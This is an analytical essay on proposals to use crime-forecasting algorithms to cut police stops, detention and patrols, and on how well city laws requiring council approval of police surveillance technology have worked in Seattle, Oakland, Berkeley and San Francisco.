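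Southerland also wants to turn the tools on police, prosecutors and judges, which he calls flipping the gaze. Researchers have already used a model to assess police decisions, though not under that name. *Abolition by Algorithm* describes work by Sharad Goel and two colleagues, who modelled New York street stops and found that 43 percent of the stops in 2011 and 2012 had less than a 1 percent chance of turning up an illegal weapon. Southerland's condition for using the tools this way is that the people most likely to suffer from harmful forecasts should be the ones who deploy them.

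Whether any of this is abolitionist depends on what cities do with the results. Spending on a hot spot doesn't reduce policing if the patrols stay and the money comes from outside the police budget. If the money comes from the police budget, the scheme fits Southerland's aim of moving resources from punishment to welfare. Flipping the gaze looks more like ordinary reform, since a police chief could respond to the New York result with a training course. But a city that banned the 43 percent of stops with almost no chance of success would measurably reduce police power.

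Looking for bad individual officers would probably achieve little. *Abolition by Algorithm* cites an estimate that if departments replaced the riskiest tenth of their officers, misconduct would fall by only 4 to 6 percent. This supports Southerland's view that the institution is the problem, and it suggests using the tools to examine policies and whole departments.

### Using prediction to abolish

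*Abolition by Algorithm* goes much further than Southerland in using forecasts. The article accepts both that policing and prison do grave harm that reform can't remove and that indiscriminate cuts to them increase serious crime. It proposes ranking people and places by forecast risk, then releasing people and withdrawing patrols, starting with the lowest risk and stopping where crime would begin to rise. According to its abstract, this could eliminate at least 40 percent of Terry stops (brief street stops that police may make on reasonable suspicion) and free "a similar share of incarcerated persons".

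| | Cautious estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in street stops | 42% | 88% |
| Cut in pretrial detention | 18.5% | 41.9% |
| Release rate for parole-eligible prisoners (20% in practice) | 50% | 80% |
| Cut in police patrols | 50% | 83–92% |

The figures for street stops come from the Goel model, which showed that police could have made 42 percent fewer stops and still found 90 percent of the weapons. The article assumes that the model would make up the other 10 percent by also finding good targets among people whom officers had not stopped.

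The 88 percent figure depends more heavily on that assumption. The riskiest 6 percent of stops produced a majority of the weapons, and the article supposes that another group of the same size, drawn from people nobody had stopped, would supply the rest. Twelve stops would then find as many weapons as 100 did. If weapons were three times harder to find in the second group, the reduction in stops would be 76 percent. These calculations are reasonable within their limits, but the model learned only from data on people who had already attracted an officer's suspicion, and it may do much worse on everyone else.

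For jails, the article relies on a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that used New York data and replaced judges' pretrial decisions with an algorithm's. No one can observe what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. The 18.5 percent figure is based on the assumption that all of them would have offended. That assumption is far too pessimistic, but the lower figure still means that the abstract's 40 percent is not a minimum for jails.

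The parole estimate comes from a simulation by Hannah Laqueur and Ryan Copus. It concerns violent crime, so it does not show how theft would change. The article suggests that algorithms might achieve a similar 80 percent release rate at sentencing, but states that it has no direct evidence for this. People who expect a low score may also expect to avoid prison, which could weaken deterrence. The article argues that retraining the algorithm on those who reoffend would restore the deterrent, but this could happen only after some people had become victims.

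The patrol figures are the weakest, and the article calls them speculative. Its high estimate assumes that police now cover 60 percent of a city to be near 30 percent of its crimes. Studies of Baton Rouge and Chicago suggest that police using algorithms could be near the same share of crimes by covering 5 or 10 percent of the city. The 60 and 30 percent figures are both assumptions, and the estimate depends on them. The feedback loop is a problem here too, because once patrols leave a district, police discover fewer offences there, and the fall in recorded offences seems to confirm that the district was safe.

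The article offers an interesting answer to the charge that its policy might worsen racial disparities. It imagines a country with a million prisoners, 33 percent of them Black, in which Black people are 12 percent of the population. An algorithm cuts the total to 100,000, but the Black share rises to 40 percent. Most fairness metrics would count this as a step backwards. The article proposes a measure called bias-impact:

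B = ((A₁ − F₁) − (A₂ − F₂)) / (A₁ − F₁)

A is the number of Black prisoners and F is the number there would be under a fair system, before (1) and after (2) the change. If fairness means matching the population share, the excess of A over F falls from 210,000 people to 28,000, so B, the proportion by which it falls, is 87 percent. This measure seems a better guide than a ratio, and Southerland has good reason to accept it because he cares more about consequences than metrics. It doesn't capture everything, because the remaining prisoners would be officially labeled as truly dangerous, and a larger share of them would be Black.

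Southerland would object more to the article's methods than to its goals. Kentucky, like Virginia, let judges ignore its algorithm's scores, and pretrial release barely rose, so the article argues that the algorithm's decisions should "have bite". The strictest version of this proposal would bar judges from overriding them. Southerland wants courts to hear the defendant's own story, but under that rule the story could not change the decision. The article also proposes replacing most traffic stops with cameras, which it concedes could catch many more violations than officers do now. It suggests issuing warnings or switching the cameras off at random, but a later government could drop either limit.

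The main risk is political, because the same ranking identifies whom to release and whom to detain. If opinion shifted, a legislature that had built the system to empty prisons could use it to fill them again by changing only the cut-off. According to the article, support for defunding the police among Democrats fell from 41 percent in June 2020 to 25 percent in 2021, after homicides rose. This risk is a good reason to insist, as Southerland does, that it matters who controls a tool. But it doesn't justify keeping people in jail until the right institution exists. For pretrial detention, where the evidence is best, a binding rule that could only release people would avoid much of the danger.

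### Where predictive policing stands

In a 2014 survey cited in Motherboard's *Minority Retort*, 38 percent of police department representatives said they already used predictive policing, and 70 percent expected to introduce it within two to five years. But Oakland's police turned the software down, and nearby Richmond cancelled its PredPol contract. Los Angeles ended its decade-long use of PredPol in spring 2020, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. Santa Cruz became the first American city to ban predictive policing that June, and Oakland's council voted unanimously for a ban in January 2021.

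PredPol, the best-known brand of predictive policing software, was renamed Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and has its own software for directing patrols, so the method was still around in 2025. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned forecasts that a person will commit a crime if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits, but the ban doesn't cover maps that forecast where crime will happen. It is hard to establish how many American police departments still use such maps in 2026, partly because forecasting is now one feature of larger policing products.

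## City laws on police surveillance, and whether oversight serves abolition

Oakland's ban on predictive policing resulted from a review under the city's police surveillance law. In 2020, the city's privacy commission was using that law to review a crime analysis program and found that it included a predictive function. The commission proposed a ban, and the council passed it in January 2021.

More than 20 American cities and counties have police surveillance laws based on Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS), a model that the ACLU and its allies have promoted since 2016. Police departments had often acquired surveillance equipment in secret, and a CCOPS law makes them ask the city council first. In *The Master's Tools and a Mission* (2023), the published version of his surveillance draft, Southerland considers whether such laws can help abolish the equipment or only make it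 respectable.

### What the model bill requires

The current version of the bill, the ACLU's *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024), applies to every city department. A department needs the council's approval before it seeks money for a surveillance technology, acquires or borrows one, or uses one in a new way. The process works like this:

1. The department publishes an impact report. This explains how the technology works, what it costs, how the department will choose locations if it doesn't cover the whole city evenly, and what harm it might do to civil rights.
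2. The department also publishes a legally enforceable use policy, with permitted and forbidden uses and rules for keeping, sharing and deleting data.
3. After at least 21 days, the council holds a public hearing and votes. It may approve the technology only if the benefits outweigh the costs, the proposal safeguards civil rights, and the technology will not have "a disparate impact on any community or group".
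4. Every year the department reports where it used the technology, with whom it shared data, what people complained about and whether any group suffered more than others. If the technology no longer meets the standard, the council must stop its use or change the policy.
5. An advisory committee, which should include the communities that police have watched most, tells the council each year who bears the burden and what to change.
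6. Anyone can sue over a violation, and a plaintiff who wins recovers legal fees.

The bill also keeps illegally gathered data out of court, except as evidence of the violation or where it might help a defendant. Equipment already in use goes through the same process. If the council hasn't approved it within 180 days of receiving the paperwork, the department must stop using it.

Taken literally, the ban on disparate impact would rule out much police surveillance, because police rarely spread cameras evenly across a city. But under the same section, approving a technology with known risks does not mean accepting the harm, so the drafters evidently expected councils to approve some risky tools. Southerland thinks weighing costs against benefits "invites approval", since most people assume police technology makes them safer. The ACLU offers an optional clause banning face recognition for cities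 that want a firmer rule.

### Four cities and three tests

Southerland studied Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco because only they had created something like the model law's advisory committee. This makes the sample favourable to community control, and three of the four cities are close neighbours. He used news reports, public records, meeting minutes and recordings, and interviews with people who wrote or carried out the laws. He warns that outsiders may never learn whether a department gave up a tool because of the law or for some other reason.

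He judges the committees by three tests from the legal scholars K. Sabeel Rahman and Jocelyn Simonson. *The Institutional Design of Community Control* (Rahman and Simonson 2020) examines the nature of a body's authority (whether it has power or only gives advice), its composition (whether it is independent and includes people who usually have no say) and its moment of authority (whether it acts early, while many options are open, or after others have made the main decisions).

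| | Advisory body | Record by early 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle (law of 2017) | Seven seats, three of them vacant | Eight police technologies approved, none rejected |
| Oakland (2018) | Nine volunteers | Bans on predictive policing and biometric surveillance |
| Berkeley (2018) | The city's police oversight board | All four technologies reviewed were approved; ban on face recognition |
| San Francisco (2019) | Eight members, nearly all city officials | Policies for two of 44 police technologies; ban on face recognition |

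All four bodies fail the first test, because the council can ignore them without giving a reason. The cities also left out some of the model's penalties. Residents can sue, but a violation is not a crime and doesn't keep evidence out of court. Seattle's law doesn't set a standard for the council's vote.

### A ban near Seattle and a lawsuit in Oakland

Seattle had already passed a weaker law in 2013, after residents learned that the police had acquired drones and a network that could track phones. It required the police to get the council's approval for such purchases. The police ignored the law and secretly bought software for monitoring social media. Reporters exposed the purchase in 2016, and the council passed the stronger law the next year.

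In 2020, a resident's public records request revealed that a detective had used Clearview AI, a face recognition service, despite the new law. Investigators concluded that the detective had acted alone, and the department issued a reprimand. The city council then confirmed that the ordinance covered face recognition. After further pressure from advocates, King County, which includes Seattle, banned government use of the technology in 2021.

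Southerland counts the ban as a success for the surveillance law, but the link is weaker than he suggests. His draft credits the city council with the ban but cites a county ordinance. In addition, a records request revealed the violation, not the reports that the surveillance law requires. The law mainly contributed a clear rule that the detective had broken, which presumably made the affair harder to dismiss. Southerland concedes that nobody can know what would have happened without the law.

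Oakland's law grew out of a fight over a $10.9 million plan to link licence plate readers, gunshot detectors and more than 700 cameras in one system. Protests led the city to limit the system to the port and airport in 2014, and the city later set up its Privacy Advisory Commission. In March 2019 the commission began to review the licence plate readers, which record every passing plate with the time and place. It found that the police had not carried out regular audits, documented requests to share the data or given the council annual reports.

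In February 2021 the commission recommended that the council ban the readers for two years. By September its chair, Brian Hofer, had sued the city over the missing audits and reports. His suit also accused the police of flying a drone twice without an emergency or a report, and of sharing data with federal agencies against their own policy. The police kept using the readers during the case. In October the commission found that police made most of their searches within 48 hours of collecting the data, although they kept it for two years. It also found that the readers had been instrumental in solving only one crime.

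The same commission had more success with a smaller proposal, a $75,000 grant that would have put cameras on private property in Chinatown and given the police access to the footage. After the commission made clear it would not support the grant, the sponsors withdrew it and the money went to street lighting. This is a small example of what Southerland wants, since it moved money from surveillance to another form of safety.

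### Where the committees fall short

Seattle's policy on licence plate readers shows the limits of a purely advisory role. The readers scanned about 37,000 plates in 24 hours, or 13.5 million a year at that rate. The city's working group asked that police delete the data after 45 days instead of 90. The council kept the 90 days, though the final policy limited access to specific criminal investigations.

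The work is also too much for volunteers. The policy document for the police readers was 353 pages long, and Jennifer Lee of the ACLU of Washington, a member of the working group, told Southerland that such reports often contained errors and omissions. Members are unpaid, so the group depends on people whose employers can spare them. Another member, Michelle Merriweather of the Urban League, said that without expertise like Lee's the process would be little more than a "rubber stamp".

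Southerland also finds that Seattle's public process reached few of the people whom the police watch most. On average, nine members of the public commented on each technology. Of those commenters, 11 percent were Black and 48 percent white, in a city that was 7 percent Black and 64 percent white. The racial breakdown alone doesn't establish the problem, because Black people made up a larger share of commenters than of the city, and 11 percent of nine commenters is one person. The city's own review is better evidence, since it found that most participants were white people from neighbourhoods with little reason to fear excessive surveillance.

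Berkeley's review was shallow. The police justified GPS trackers by saying they helped catch bike thieves, but gave no figures, and the oversight commission said little in public beyond confirming that it had weighed the costs and benefits. It reportedly recommended that officers record more with their body cameras. San Francisco's review was slow, and its law lets police keep using their existing equipment until the review is finished. More than two years after the law passed, 42 of the department's 44 listed technologies still had no approved policy. The model bill's 180-day limit would have dealt with this delay.

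The bans and approvals roughly fit the third test. Berkeley meant its face recognition ban to be pre-emptive, although public records showed that the city had already acquired the technology. Oakland's commission proposed its ban on predictive policing while still reviewing the program that contained the function. Body cameras and licence plate readers, which were already part of police work, generally survived. A few cases can't prove it, but the laws seem to work best on technology that police don't yet depend on. Stopping a tool before police start using it is still useful, because the department won't build its routines around it.

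### The master's tools

Some abolitionists think these laws do more harm than good. In *Fuck the Police, Trust the People* (2020), the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a volunteer group from the Skid Row neighbourhood of Los Angeles, attacks reformers for trusting the state to regulate surveillance. The coalition's founder, Hamid Khan, and Pete White, who runs another community group in the neighbourhood, developed the argument in *Police Surveillance Can't Be Reformed. It Must Be Abolished* (2021).

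Khan and White argue that police will describe their tools in the most flattering terms and that politicians will approve the tools. Officials can then answer any complaint by pointing to the vote. Khan and White also object to the democratic principle behind the laws. Most white Americans once supported segregation, which didn't make it just, and a majority today might support harsh surveillance of a minority.

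Khan and White's evidence is less decisive than their principle. In Los Angeles, more than 98 percent of those who responded to a request for comment opposed a face recognition system, but the police department adopted it anyway. Under a CCOPS law, the council would have made that decision. Khan and White also cite New York, where the police published reports that presented all their surveillance as harmless. New York's law requires disclosure but does not require a council vote, so it is a poor test of the full CCOPS model.

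In *Police Technology and the Danger of Reform* (2022), Shakeer Rahman, a lawyer with the coalition, adds an example of reform reviving a programme. In 2019 the Los Angeles police ended Operation LASER, which had produced lists of supposed "chronic offenders", a fifth of whom had never been arrested. A year later the department announced a new data programme in the language of efficiency and accountability. But official oversight produced one of the abolitionists' best facts. The figure of a fifth comes from a review by the police commission's own inspector general, which appeared the month before LASER ended.

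Southerland expresses the coalition's objection through a line from the poet Audre Lorde: "the master's tools will never dismantle the master's house". Law is one of those tools, and he accepts that legal procedure can make bad policing look legitimate. In reply, he first cites the geographer Ruth Wilson Gilmore, who stresses the apostrophe in "master's" because she is concerned with who owns and controls the tools. He also draws on the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who argues that people without power can sometimes cause a crisis in an institution by using its own logic against it.

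In August 2020, when many protesters wanted to cut police budgets, the progressive news site Common Dreams published a more practical defence of the ACLU's campaign. A department that loses officers may replace them with cheaper cameras and software, as happened in Camden, New Jersey, after the city dissolved its police force in 2013. Cutting the equipment budget wouldn't prevent this, because police can also use donations or seized assets. A CCOPS law covers equipment from any source, and voters can remove a council that approves too much of it.

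This is a good argument for controlling acquisitions, and abolitionists need an answer to it. The appeal to voters is weaker, because if most voters approve of watching a poor neighbourhood, elections won't protect its residents. This is Khan and White's point about majorities.

### Southerland's ratchet

Southerland calls a CCOPS law a possible "ratchet", a limited gain that advocates can use to win larger ones. He has three proposals.

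The first is to give public defenders a role in oversight. Defenders have ties to the people under surveillance, and they have had to learn how the equipment works, which gives them technical knowledge that Seattle's volunteers mostly lacked. They might check police reports or even have authority over approvals. Southerland admits that defenders are overworked and underfunded, and that they can be complicit in the system. The draft's abstract mentioned "criminal legal system actors" as a route to community power, but the published article's abstract does not.

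He would also amend the laws, which could give committees paid members, expert staff, subpoena power, and the authority to fine departments, veto approvals or take a tool out of service. Councils would presume against surveillance, and police could overcome that presumption only by meeting a measure chosen by the communities most at risk. These amendments would help most with the problem in Oakland, where police faced no penalty for failing to report. They might also be the hardest change to pass, since a council would have to give up some of its own power.

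His third proposal needs no new legislation. He compares it to the work of abolitionist lawyers who took cases under the Fugitive Slave Law of 1850 to obstruct the law. Advocates can use each hearing to recruit allies, each annual review to demand that a tool be phased out, and each cost report to argue for spending the money on something else. In San Diego, a campaign against cameras on streetlights brought together fiscal conservatives who disliked the $30 million budget, liberals who wanted proper deliberation, and radicals who needed to know what the police were buying. The campaign stopped the project and produced an oversight bill, but the bill's final passage had stalled when Southerland wrote.

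Nashville gives some support to this approach. Its law requires a council vote on certain technologies, and opponents of licence plate readers used that requirement to force a long public debate. The council shelved one proposal in April 2021 and put off another vote that September. A required vote gives protesters a date to organise around and council members to pressure, but they can sometimes win without one. In New York, public outrage made the police withdraw a robot dog in 2021 without a council vote.

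### Three discouraging precedents

Southerland supplies the best evidence against his own proposal. He describes three earlier attempts to control police and surveillance, none of which worked well.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, approved 99.97 percent of government applications between 1979 and 2012. The comparison with CCOPS reviews is imperfect, because the court meets in secret and hears only the government's side, while CCOPS hearings are public and opponents can speak. A high approval rate can also hide some of oversight's successes, because officials may drop a proposal they expect to lose. A count of rejections would miss Oakland's Chinatown cameras, for example. But Seattle and Berkeley held their reviews in public and still approved every police technology they had considered.

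Civilian review boards, which examine complaints against officers, failed mostly because they lacked power. In a 2014 study of the 50 largest police departments, only six had boards with any authority over discipline. Southerland's amendments are a direct response to this weakness.

The Wiretap Act of 1968 is the most troubling of the three, because it already had much of what he wants to add. Police needed a warrant and had to show that other methods had failed or were too dangerous. Courts could exclude evidence and award damages. Yet wiretapping increased over the following decades as Congress expanded the list of crimes that justified it. Before the act, the country had come close to outlawing wiretaps altogether, so regulation may have prevented a ban.

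San Francisco has since loosened its own law in a similar way. In March 2024 its voters passed Proposition E, which lets police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy for it. By then officers may rely on the technology, and the city has lost the chance to decide early, which Southerland considers the law's greatest strength. Voters and legislatures can therefore undo the limits that oversight laws place on police.

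The danger of legitimizing surveillance therefore depends on what opponents could have won otherwise. Where they can win a ban, as they could for face recognition in these cities, they should press for it and treat a use policy as a defeat. But if police already have the equipment and no council will remove it, opponents give up much less by accepting a CCOPS law, which at least lets people find out what the police have. Southerland's approach allows for both strategies, but he says little about how advocates should tell the two situations apart.

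### The tyrant test

In *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test*, the legal scholar Ferguson (2021) takes a third position. He proposes assuming that the government will abuse any surveillance power and designing the restraints on that basis. Some technologies could remain, but only if overlapping community institutions had "real authority" and individuals had rights they could enforce. He thinks existing approaches, which either trust the police, treat every new technology as a trap, or rely on rules and audits, are inadequate.

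Ferguson shares the coalition's suspicion of the police but doesn't conclude that every tool must be eliminated. None of the four cities would pass his test because their committees can only advise. The ACLU's model comes closer because it lets people sue and excludes illegally gathered evidence, but its committee is also advisory. Southerland's proposed amendments would supply much of the missing authority. Their goals still differ, because Southerland would keep trying to shrink even a well-restrained surveillance system that Ferguson would accept.

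Ferguson takes his model from the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. Southerland gives a reason to doubt that choice. Courts have made so many exceptions to the amendment's warrant requirement that the requirement no longer covers most searches outside homes and offices. Much surveillance also happens in public, where the amendment's protection is weakest. A test that assumes officials will abuse their power also has to account for the possibility that judges will allow the abuse.
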